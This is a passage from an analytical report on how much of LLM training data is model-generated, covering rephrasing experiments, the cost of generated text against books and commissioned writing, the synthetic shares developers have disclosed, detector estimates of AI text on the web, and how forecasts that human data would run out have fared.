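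Kang and colleagues' results also depend on their measure of success, which was how well models predicted human text from 15 collections. A model that had learned to answer questions clearly would get little credit for it. They acknowledge that low prediction error isn't the final goal and that tests of ability would be a useful addition.

### The best mixture when human text is scarce

In that search, the alternative to generated text was an ample supply of new web pages. A developer that has used up its good human text instead chooses between generated text and repeating pages the model has already been trained on.

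*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* tests this choice with 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Training twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average score of 45.5% on 14 benchmarks, and training on 20 billion tokens of human text without repetition gave 46.2%. Training once on the 10 billion tokens, plus 10 billion tokens of generated rephrasings of the same pages, gave 49.2%.

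The gains carried over to larger models. DatologyAI's rephrased dataset, BeyondWeb, made up 40% of the training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.7%. A model trained on ordinary web text scored 56.6%, a level the BeyondWeb model passed after 23 billion of its 180 billion tokens. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rephrased better pages than the ordinary web text in the comparison, so rephrasing accounts for only part of the gain. The company also kept the rephrased share fixed at 40% or 50%, so the results don't show whether 70% would have been even better.

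Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, varied the mix of human and rephrased text. They started with 72 billion tokens of web text and kept the best tenth. They then trained a rephraser with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for better writing and for preserving the original's meaning, structure and length. In models of 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters, training on equal parts of human and rephrased text improved average scores on 22 tasks by 3.7% to 14.5% relative to the human text alone.

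With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they held the human text at 7.2 billion tokens and added increasing amounts of rephrased text. A generated share of 50% gave the best score, 67% did about as well, and 75% did worse. They think the score dropped because reaching 75% meant accepting poorer rewrites. If so, a better rephraser could raise the limit by supplying more good rewrites.

The same two researchers went further in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They gave each model only a tenth of the human text that would have been optimal for its size, then had generators rephrase that text and turn it into exercises. Whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the generators to produce text on what the model had not yet learned. If a rephrased document is about as long as its source, generated text made up more than half of the training set from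 the start, and each round added more.

The 2-billion-parameter model trained with generated text scored an average of 58.6% across nine tasks, compared with 54.5% for one that just repeated the human text. A model trained on the same number of tokens, all fresh human text, scored 57.8%. Generated text therefore did slightly better than fresh human text, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the generators started from a model that had already learned from far more text than the 4 billion human tokens in the experiment.

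Having more human text also made the generated text more useful. The method was worth 3.4 times as many tokens as repetition with 400 million human tokens, 5.2 times as many with 800 million, and 8.6 times as many with 1.2 billion. A developer with more human text therefore gains more by generating text from it, which is a good reason to keep collecting human writing even after it becomes the minority of training data.

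*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the sceptics' best evidence for the case where human data is scarce. The method pairs related web pages, trains a model to write one page of a pair given the other, and uses that model to write new pages. In one case, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines from a forum post comparing San Diego coffeehouses. The method uses no stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the human pages.

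Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using only 10 billion tokens of distinct human text. They varied the share of generated text from zero to 50%, and scores on most question-answering tests peaked at 37.5%. In a larger run, with 1 trillion training tokens and 50 billion distinct human ones, the model did best with 12.5% generated text, which beat 25% on every test but one. The other seven eighths of its training data was human text, repeated more than 17 times.

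One likely reason is factual errors. At the smaller scale, 15.1% of the new pages contained them, compared with 1.8% of the human ones. At the larger scale, 8.7% of the new pages did. Even so, the generated pages delivered 42% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct human text would have brought in the smaller run, and 48% in the larger one.

| Experiment | Model size | Human source of the generated text | Shares compared | Best share |
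|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, rephrasing | Up to 3 billion | Whole web pages | 0–100% | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues, textbooks | Up to 3 billion | Topics only | 0–100% | Under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |
| BeyondWeb | Up to 8 billion | Whole web pages | 40% or 50%, fixed | Not tested |
| Yu and Xiong | 1.4 billion | Whole web pages | 50%, 67%, 75% | 50%, with 67% close |
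| *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* | Up to 2 billion | Whole web pages | Probably over 50% | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 200 billion tokens | 3 billion | A seed page, used loosely | 0–50% | 37.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion | A seed page, used loosely | 0–25% | 12.5% |

### Why staying close to a human source helps

The high shares in the table all come from experiments in which the generator stayed close to a human document. A model rephrasing a page about a river can take the river's length from the page, but a model writing from a prompt has to rely on what it learned in training. Kang and colleagues got poor results from textbooks generated from topics, and Yang and colleagues found that the best share of loosely related pages was low.

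In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the full method closed 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh human text for the smallest model, but only 39% without the reward for staying faithful to the source. When asked to turn pages into exercises, an untrained generator was faithful 35% of the time, while the trained one was faithful 96% of the time. A simple prompt such as "rewrite this page" may therefore produce much less faithful text than a developer expects.

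Text written from prompts can still improve a model. Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks and stories, raised the score of DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model from 56.6% to 58.6% when it made up 40% of the training data. But in a smaller test, DatologyAI found that having a model summarise web pages helped nearly as much. Much of the gain from generated textbooks may come from packing information more densely, which a developer can do without relying on the generator's memory.

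The meaning of a crossover depends on whether rephrased text counts as generated or human. The experiments are consistent with a generated share of one half or more if rephrased text is included. Without it, they offer little support for passing one half in pretraining, because the best shares for text that models wrote freely were lower.

### Models trained only on generated text

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to produce coherent English from TinyStories alone, but only simple stories for young children. Microsoft's Phi models applied the idea to practical tasks, and DatologyAI credits them with outperforming models up to ten times larger. But they were trained on raw web pages as well as generated textbooks. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of the later Phi-4 acknowledged that generated text could limit a model's factual grounding and lead it to make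 more false statements.

Controlled comparisons give mixed results. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text alone was no better than the raw crawl, and their projections suggest it would be worse for larger models. In Yu and Xiong's tests, however, the best rephrased text alone beat the best human text alone. They used a specially trained rephraser and filtered out its weaker output, whereas the earlier study used a standard model with only light filtering. Both teams got their best results from a mixture, so neither found a reason to drop human text.

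Training on text written by a stronger model can also give a misleading impression of what generated text can do. Yang and colleagues note that students trained only on a teacher's text often learn much faster at first but converge on the teacher's ability. This is fine for a company that wants a small, cheap model, but the developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher to copy.

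### Whether there is a ceiling, and where

The experiments suggest that the best share of generated text depends on what the developer would otherwise use. If the developer still has good pages the model has never seen, a share of about a third may be enough. If it would otherwise train on the same pages a fifth or tenth time, faithful rewrites can make up half the training set or more. A fixed ceiling below one half therefore looks unlikely for rephrased text, though a low ceiling is still plausible for text that a model writes freely.

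A ceiling on the generated share would not let human text keep up with the growth of training sets for long. With H human tokens and a maximum generated share of s, the largest possible training set is H/(1 − s). If the effective stock of human text is 400 trillion tokens and training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a ceiling of 30% allows a set of 571 trillion tokens and postpones the end of growth by only five months. A ceiling of 67% allows 1,200 trillion and postpones it by 15 months. Developers would then have to find other data or stop enlarging their training sets, and human text could keep its majority only if they stopped.

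These results come from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest in the table had 8 billion parameters, and the ones used to compare several shares had at most 3 billion. Their training sets had at most 1 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Llama 3 used in 2024. Kang and colleagues found that a generated share of 67% became slightly worse than 33% as models got larger, but slightly better as training sets got larger. Frontier developers increase both, so the results don't show whether the best generated share would rise or fall.

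Other results on scale also conflict. The benefit that Yu and Xiong measured shrank from 14.5% in their smallest model to 3.7% in their largest, though longer training raised it to 4.7%. DatologyAI's improvement over ordinary web text stayed near 7 percentage points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Applying either trend to a frontier model means extrapolating across a roughly hundredfold increase in size.

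A more serious problem is that frontier developers have only their own earlier models to use as generators. In most of these experiments, the developer of a small model used a generator that had learned from much more text than the small model ever saw, so some of the apparent benefit of rephrasing could be knowledge passed on from the generator. However, rephrasing may not need a strong generator. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* found little gain from rephrasers above 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found text from a 70-billion-parameter model no more useful than text from one with 8 billion.

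The benchmarks may also miss the damage sceptics fear most, because most of them ask fairly easy questions about science, everyday situations or short passages. A model could answer these well even after losing obscure details like the village festival. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, even the faithful rewrites were somewhat more predictable than the human pages, and the paper leaves the remaining gap to future work. These experiments also covered only one round of training, while a frontier developer may use each model to rewrite text for the next. A small loss of variety in each generation would take years to show up.

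## What generated text costs compared with human text

None of the experiments on mixtures included the price of the text. A web page, a used book and a commissioned essay have very different prices, so price favors generated text over only some human text. This limits the popular argument that developers will switch to generated text because models keep getting cheaper to run and human data is "extremely expensive", as Gomez put it.

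### Three prices for human text

Scraped text costs almost nothing. Common Crawl gives its archive away, and developers can reuse last year's copy for free. Sorting the pages takes some computing. If a classifier with 100 million parameters reads everything and the developer keeps a tenth of it, sorting takes about 2 billion operations per token kept, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token read. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that token takes 600 billion. Some libraries also give text away. Harvard released nearly one million old books in 254 languages to AI researchers in June 2025, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025).

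Most newer books cost money. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions of Books* (Price, 2026) excerpts a Washington Post report on court filings about Anthropic's "Project Panama". Within about a year, the company spent tens of millions of dollars to buy millions of books and slice off their spines for scanning. That is roughly a few dollars to a few tens of dollars a book. If a book costs $10 and has 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, its text costs $100 per million tokens.

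Licences seem to cost about the same. Oli Huggins, an executive at the publisher Packt, told 钛媒体 that offers for a permanent training licence are roughly $10 a book, which Huggins considers economically unattractive. The prices may match because Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on legally purchased books was fair use, so a developer that finds a licence too expensive can buy a used copy and scan it. Anthropic had approached major publishers first, but the court found that those talks "withered", according to Le360's *Project Panama*. The ruling may not last. The bookseller Brown, in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, expects the copyright questions to take years to settle and probably to reach the Supreme Court. A different outcome would let publishers ask for much more.

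Text written to order is in another class altogether. Villalobos and colleagues imagine 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day:

40 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 10 million ≈ 70 trillion words ≈ 88 trillion tokens a year

They put the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Each $100 billion adds about $1,100 to the cost of a million tokens, so a wage bill of $300 billion, or $30,000 per typist, comes to $3,400 per million. At that rate, matching the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens would take four and a half years and cost $1.4 trillion. These figures are too low because they assume that the typists work every day of the year and never stop to think. A writer on the same pay who finishes 1,000 words a day costs 19 times as much per token, or about $66,000 per million.

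### The computation behind a generated token

As with rollouts, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six. (Only active parameters count, since many large models use just some of their parameters for any one token.) For a generator with N active parameters and a trained model with M:

generation ÷ training = 2N ÷ 6M = N ÷ 3M

If the generator and the model being trained are the same size, generating the text adds a third to the compute needed to train on it. Rephrasing takes a bit more compute, since the generator also has to process the original page.

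Generating text takes a lot of compute when the developer discards most of it. A developer that keeps one candidate in ten must still generate all ten, which takes 20N operations per kept token. If the generator and the trained model are the same size, that is 3.3 times the compute needed to train on the token. Keeping one in a hundred raises the ratio to 33, and that rate is realistic when a model rarely solves the problem and the developer wants only correct solutions.

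Reuse works in the other direction. A developer pays for a generated dataset once and can train on it several times, or use it for a whole family of models. If k is the share of the text it keeps and r is the number of times it trains on each kept token, the ratio becomes:

generation ÷ training = (N ÷ 3M) × e ÷ (k × r)

The remaining factor, e, measures how much less efficiently chips work during generation than during training. A chip processes all the tokens of a document at once in training, but it generates them one at a time and fetches the model's parameters from memory at every step, so it is idle much of the time. Generating many documents together reduces this idle time but doesn't eliminate it.

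### Checking the formula against published pipelines

Niklaus and colleagues report how many Nvidia H100 chip-hours it took to generate several datasets. Their own, FinePhrase, used a generator with 1.7 billion parameters and took about 14,700 hours for 486 billion tokens, or 30,000 hours per trillion. REWIRE, an earlier dataset, used a generator with 70 billion parameters and took about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens, or 880,000 hours per trillion.

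Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 188,000 hours per trillion tokens on a similar chip. Generating those tokens with FinePhrase's method would have added 16% to that time, while REWIRE's method would have taken 4.7 times as many hours as the training itself.

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so with e set to 1 the formula predicts 1.5% for FinePhrase and 63% for REWIRE. The actual figures are about ten and seven times as high, respectively. Part of the gap comes from work the formula leaves out, such as reading the source pages and, for REWIRE, planning each rewrite before writing it. The rest presumably comes from idle chips. Epoch AI's assumptions about reinforcement learning imply a penalty of only two or three, so a large company with well-tuned software may do much better than these pipelines. The last column below uses a penalty of eight.

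| Generator's size relative to the trained model | Share kept | Times used | Generation ÷ training, operations only | With e = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All | 1 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Equal | One in ten | 1 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Equal | One in ten | 10 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| One hundredth | All | 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| One hundredth | One in ten | 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The generator's size matters most to the cost, and for rephrasing the generator can be small. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model of 6.2 billion parameters on text from generators of different sizes. Increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the trained model's average benchmark score by 2.46 points, while increasing it further to 12 billion added only 0.21. Generators of 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much chip time and usually gave worse results. REWIRE's complicated prompt was an exception,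 and worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator than with a smaller one. DatologyAI and Kang and colleagues also found that small generators can be used for rephrasing.

Strict filtering may be poor value as well. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for maths problems with worked solutions, only 68% of a sample from SmolLM2, their preferred generator, had complete solutions, while Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time. Yet SmolLM2's text trained better models, apparently because it was more varied. Of 1,000 sampled Qwen 3 outputs, 115 began with identical text. A developer that discarded every incomplete SmolLM2 solution would have paid 47% more per kept item and might have lost some of that variety.

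All this is cheap in dollars. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of V3.

| Text | Approximate price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Near zero |
| FinePhrase (1.7-billion-parameter generator) | $0.06 |
| REWIRE (70-billion-parameter generator) | $1.80 |
| Used books in bulk, or book licences | $100 |
| Typed to order without pause | $3,400 |
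| Composed at 1,000 words a day | $66,000 |

Companies charge from well under a dollar to tens of dollars per million tokens of output for access to their models. The REWIRE figure falls inside that range, and even the top of the range is far below the price of a used book. A developer that exhausted human text in 2028 and wanted another 400 trillion tokens could produce them for about $24 million with FinePhrase's method, or $700 million with REWIRE's. A company that spends billions on data centres could afford either. These estimates don't show whether a model would still learn anything from 400 trillion tokens of rewritten pages.

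### What developers still pay people for

Someone is still buying old books for their text at perhaps $100 per million tokens, even though generated text can cost six cents. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) found shipping records for two loads of used books that reached the United States in February and April 2026. The British branch of Better World Books, which supplied Anthropic, sent them to Datamation, which scanned books for Anthropic. The loads weighed 26.5 tons, or roughly 66,000 books at 400 grams each. That is about 6.6 billion tokens for perhaps $660,000, and FinePhrase's method would generate as many for $400. The records don't name Anthropic as the customer, though the route matches the one described in its court case.

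Sellers elsewhere report that buyers barely look at the price. Jessica DuPont, a bookseller in Troy, New York, began to receive as many as 60 orders a day in March from companies with names like "Green Parrot Project", according to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (2026). DuPont raised prices by 10% and the orders kept coming. The orders brought in about $38,000 in two months after the marketplace's 20% commission. At 60 books a day, that would be about $13 a book before commission, but the real average was probably higher because 60 was the daily maximum.

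The buyers' identities are mostly inferred. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* describes a seller who hid location trackers in two books. One tracker stopped at an Illinois address that matched a large book-scanning company. The other passed an intersection in Las Vegas near at least two Amazon facilities and ended up in Mexicali, apparently at a paper-recycling plant. Amazon told the reporters it buys books to help develop and improve its products. Anthropic says it buys through regular markets and doesn't destroy rare books.

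ISBNdb, a book database, offered on its website to source up to a million books for AI companies. The offer was widely repeated, but ISBNdb later told Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'*, that it never launched the service. In December, Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) still described many of the bulk buyers as unidentified.

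The books that buyers have ordered suggest why the price matters so little. They include *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*, commentaries on Theophrastus and a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure. A model can rephrase what its training data contained about medieval marriage, but it cannot supply the contents of court records that were missing from that data. A book printed before 2022 also almost certainly contains no chatbot text. And once a developer has bought a book, using a model to rephrase it in several ways costs very little, so cheap generation makes the book more worth buying.

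Some purchases still look extravagant. Brown sold four books for $439 to buyers he believes are AI companies, though he can't be sure what happened to the books. One was a $150 first edition from Dr. Seuss's Beginner Books series. If it has 2,000 words, a high estimate for such a book, the text cost $60,000 per million tokens, about as much as commissioning a new text of that length.

Books can't keep human text the majority of training data at any price, because there are too few. ISBNdb's catalogue lists over 111 million books. Buying one copy of each at $10 would cost $1.1 billion and yield about 11 trillion tokens, less than Meta used for Llama 3. Many entries must be editions of the same work, and prices would surely rise long before anyone bought them all.

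That hypothetical library would cost less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which received final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 500,000 books, or $3,000 a book and $30,000 per million tokens. The $3,000 reflects what Anthropic stood to lose in court over claims that it had downloaded pirated copies, for which the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work. It is not the going rate for human writing, although people sometimes treat it that way. Anthropic's lawful purchases at the time cost a few hundred times less per book.

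Developers also pay experts to write tasks and build the environments in which models practise. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Developers can spend on this scale even if people write only a tiny share of the training tokens. Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour and needs ten hours to write and test one task. The 200,000 tasks in the earlier coding-agent example would then cost $200 million, while the 2.6 trillion tokens of rollouts would cost about $4.6 million to generate at REWIRE's rate. About 98% of the total would go to people. If the rollouts came from a frontier model that cost ten times as much to run, people would still receive about four fifths of the total.

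### Where cost decides the mixture

Contrary to the popular argument, generated text costs more than the ordinary web pages it would replace, and always will, because the pages are free. The obvious reason to use it anyway is that training is expensive too. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost about $0.38 per million tokens. Spending another six cents per million tokens on rephrasing pays off if the model learns at least 16% more from each rephrased token than from each raw one. For a model with ten times as many active parameters, 1.6% is enough.

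Small-scale results easily meet that standard, up to a point. Niklaus and colleagues varied the generated share from 10% to 90% and found gains over the best ordinary web text throughout. Scores peaked at a share between 60% and 80%, higher than Kang and colleagues or Yu and Xiong found. However, the models were small, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that question-and-answer formats may help partly because they resemble the benchmarks. Models trained on the structured formats also did worse on common-sense tests than those trained on web text, and removing all web text lowered scores for all four formats.

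If rephrased text comes to make up more than half of pretraining data, it will be because of its quality. Free generation would lower the break-even point for V3 from 16% to zero, but that would hardly change anyone's decision. A developer that finds rephrased text unhelpful beyond a 40% share won't go to 60% just because the price has fallen from six cents to one.

Cost matters much more when a small generator isn't good enough. At REWIRE's price, generated text has to be worth 5.7 times as much per token as free web text to break even, and a tenfold fall in generation cost would lower that to about 1.5. Cost also matters more for hard reasoning problems, because only a strong model can solve them and the developer may discard most of the attempts. In reinforcement learning, the generator is the model being trained, so it cannot be small. Cheaper computation there leads directly to more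 rollouts, which raise the generated share of training data across all stages.

Human data of this kind comes from experts rather than web pages, and generated solutions have long been cheaper. The task itself is now the expensive part, because a person may need hours to prepare a checkable answer or a working environment. At $2 per chip-hour, EnvFactory's automatically built environments cost roughly 11 cents per success, compared with $1,000 for the programmer's task above. If models learn anywhere near as much from such environments as from human-built ones, the price of tasks could fall much faster than the price of tokens, and developers could afford far more rollouts.

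## How the forecasts have fared against disclosed training sets

Rephrasing web pages has been cheap for years. If large developers find the results as useful as small-scale experiments suggest, their technical reports should show generated text making up a growing share of training sets. The reports partly support this, but developers have published that share only for models below the frontier, and the companies with the strongest models do not disclose it.

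### The shares that developers have published

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* of December 2024 gives an unusually full breakdown of the model's training data. Microsoft pretrained Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source of Phi-4's pretraining text | Share of tokens read | Distinct tokens | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1,300 billion | 1.2 |
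| Rephrased web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other generated text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly generated | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Even if none of the code is counted as generated, generated text made up 55% of the tokens Phi-4 was trained on, or 40% if rephrased pages count as human. By the broader definition, which counts those pages as generated, Phi-4 passed the crossover in pretraining two years ago. It did so because the same generated text was used repeatedly. Outside the code, Microsoft had only 580 billion distinct generated tokens, or 18% of all the distinct tokens in the table. Counting distinct tokens can therefore cut the generated share by two thirds, though it can also raise it.

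Much of Phi-4's generated text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far stronger model, so Phi-4 is weak evidence about frontier developers, which have no stronger model to copy.

Arcee, a small American company, released a much larger model, Trinity Large, in January 2026. It has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion, or at least 47%, were model-generated. DatologyAI prepared the data and specialises in rephrasing, so the share would presumably be much lower if rephrased text counted as human. DatologyAI also sells this kind of data, so Trinity Large's share may be at the high end of what developers use.

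The large Chinese developers are vaguer about how much of their training data is model-generated. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Its technical report describes using earlier Qwen models to write "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. That could mean two trillion tokens, about 6% of the total, or ten trillion, about 28%.

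Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, including some text rephrased by a model. In a test on encyclopedia text, a model trained ten times on the original answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rephrasings answered 28.9%. Moonshot then rephrased each of its knowledge collections at most twice. If Kimi K2 was trained equally often on every version, generated text made up at most two thirds of any one collection, but Moonshot's report does not include the share of the training set that came from these collections.

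| Model | Pretraining tokens | Generated share of pretraining | Near the frontier at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | No figure | Yes, in its largest version |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 10 trillion | 55% or more | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | No figure | Yes |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | Probably 6% or more | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | No figure | Yes |
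| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 47% or more | No |

"Near" overstates how close some of these models were to the frontier. Closed models from American companies generally led throughout this period, and the best open-weight models were some months behind.

Generated data passed half of the total earlier in post-training, and by a wider margin. In its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* of June 2024, Nvidia reported that models had generated over 98% of its post-training data and that people had annotated only about 20,000 examples. The model was large and, by the standards of the time, strong. But its post-training data was tiny next to the 9 trillion tokens used in pretraining, so it barely changes the generated share across all stages.

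Reinforcement learning rollouts can raise the model-generated share of training data. DeepSeek-R1's rollouts totaled an estimated 2 trillion tokens, which puts the model-generated share of its pretraining and reinforcement learning tokens at 12% even if all of the pretraining text is counted as human. For most other models, developers publish neither the number of rollouts nor their average length.

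### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave out

In 2023, OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists public web data, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, but gives no quantities. At the model's launch, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used earlier models such as o3 to create a curriculum for GPT-5, but he didn't say how large the curriculum was.

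Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, mentions data the company generated internally. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists AI-generated synthetic data among the sources. So all three companies train on generated data, but an outsider cannot tell whether it makes up 5% of their pretraining or 75%.

European rules do little to help test the forecasts. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the training data summary that developers must release. Developers have to disclose whether they used generated data and which models wrote it, but they report the amount of text only in broad bands. The top band is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's training set from 2024 would fall in the same band as one 20 times larger.

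### Generated text that arrives unlabelled

A developer may not know what share of its training data is model-generated. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 *Nature* article on R1 that some of the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had collected these pages in an ordinary web crawl and had not added them on purpose.

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more. They flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot.

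The more famous figure of 35% covers only pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center identified these pages by the publication dates in their code, which only 10% to 15% of pages have. Pew acknowledges that dated pages are not a random subset of the web, so the figure may not hold for all new pages. It does match a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

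The detector makes mistakes, flagging about 1% of pages in the 2021 and 2022 snapshots, when there was hardly any AI text to find. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true figures for July 2026 are about 9% of all pages and 34% of the newer dated ones, so false alarms alone have little effect on the estimates.

Verdicts on single pages are much less reliable. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are human-written, the detectors would have agreed on about 90% even if they had flagged pages at random, judging by Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61). If both flagged the same number of pages, each caught only about 63% of the pages the other flagged. A developer that tried to remove generated pages one by one would delete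 a lot of human writing and keep a lot of AI text.

The generated share of tokens may also differ from the 10% share of pages. A score of 0.2 can mean that a person wrote the page and had a chatbot tidy it up. Training sets also include years of older crawls, in which generated pages are rarer. Still, a small amount of unlabelled generated text can push a training set past the crossover when the known share is close to half. Models are known to have generated 8 trillion of Trinity Large's training tokens, and it would pass the crossover if they had also written 6% of the other 9 trillion.

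Developers that want recent human writing can still find it. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains but only about 1% on .edu and .gov domains, barely above its usual false-alarm rate. The .com share had doubled in 18 months, from 4.7% in the second half of 2024. If it kept doubling at that rate, half of all .com pages would show signs of AI authorship around the end of 2029. "Human web text" would then be a doubtful label for any new crawl, regardless of how much data developers generated themselves.

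### The scores

Most of the forecasts that give a date are about something other than the tokens used to train frontier models, so the verdicts below depend partly on how one interprets the forecasts.

| Forecast | What it counted | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: 60% by 2024 | Artificial data of any kind, in all AI | Gartner's later baseline for 2024 was 20% | Wrong, if the two figures count the same thing |
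| Epoch AI (2022): high-quality text used up before 2026 | About 10 trillion tokens | Training sets passed 10 trillion in 2024 and kept growing | Right about demand, wrong about supply |
| Musk: human data exhausted in 2024 | "Human knowledge", undefined | The largest disclosed sets of 2024 had under 20 trillion tokens | Wrong for public text as a whole |
| Raphael: "already run out" by October 2025 | Undefined | Disclosed sets had reached about 40 trillion | Wrong for public text as a whole |
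| 75% of businesses making synthetic customer data by 2026 | Businesses | Training reports contain nothing relevant | Needs a survey of businesses |
| Epoch AI (2025): exhaustion "plausible" before 2027 | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | No disclosed set comes close | Unsupported, but closed developers could have done it |
| Epoch AI (2024): median of 2028 | About 400 trillion tokens | On trend in 2025, behind it in early 2026 | Open |
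| Gartner: 80% by 2028 | "Data used by AIs" | No frontier developer publishes a share | Open |
| Gartner: real data overshadowed by 2030 | Artificial data of any kind | Not due | Open, and needs a threshold |

The table leaves out forecasts without a deadline: Altman's "soon all data", Silver and Sutton's "imminent" era of experience, and Gartner's 2026 prediction about AI-generated material in nearly all web sources. Three and a half years after Altman's remark, it is not literally true of any of the large models whose data is described above. Pew's figures count pages rather than whole websites, so they cannot be used to test Gartner's prediction.

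### Gartner's percentages

Gartner's forecast of 60% by 2024 looks far too high for pretraining. Phi-4 came within five points of that share, or exceeded it if enough of its code was model-generated, but nothing Meta or DeepSeek published about their 2024 flagship models suggests a comparable figure. The share was well over 60% in Nemotron-4's post-training, but that is only one stage of one model's training, and Gartner's forecast was for AI as a whole.

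Gartner's own later baseline, which put the synthetic share of data at 20% for 2024, is stronger evidence against its earlier forecast. Unless the two figures measure different things, the forecast overestimated the ratio of synthetic to real data by a factor of six.

If the ratio of synthetic to real data doubles every year from its 2024 level to reach the forecast 80% share in 2028, synthetic data makes up 33% in 2025, 50% in 2026 and 67% in 2027. Applied to language models, the forecast puts the crossover in 2026. Trinity Large's 47% in January is close to that path, but this is probably a coincidence because Gartner's examples had little to do with language models. Qwen3's synthetic share in 2025 was at least about 6%, which is consistent with the forecast's 33% but also with a much lower share.

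### The claims that human text had run out

Musk and Raphael were talking about the past, so their claims are the easiest to test. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had the largest training set disclosed in 2024 that can be compared with Musk's claim. Its 18 trillion tokens were 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock for that year. Seven months later, Alibaba doubled the size of the training set for Qwen3. Some of the added text was generated, and some was extracted by a model from PDF documents, which ordinary crawlers had been unable to do. Developers evidently still had human text to add, even if they had already collected the easy part.

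### Epoch AI's dates

The 2022 forecast was close on how much data developers would want but wrong about the supply. Its median estimates had training sets using up the stock of high-quality text, about 10 trillion tokens, by early or mid-2024. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, though not all of them would have met the forecast's strict standard for quality.

The forecast underestimated the supply of text because developers found that well-filtered web pages could replace much of the curated text. So the end of 2025, by which the 2022 version had projected that the text would run out, passed without a visible shortage. People who still cite 2026 as the year the text runs out are relying on an estimate of the stock, and the largest training sets had exceeded that estimate at least threefold by then.

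The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens implies training sets of 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, matching the first figure. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released that month, used about 40 trillion, including images and video.

The large open releases of early 2026 fell below the trend. DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by adding about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images to K2's 15.5 trillion. Both totals are well under half of 86 trillion, and the trend would by now require about 150 trillion.

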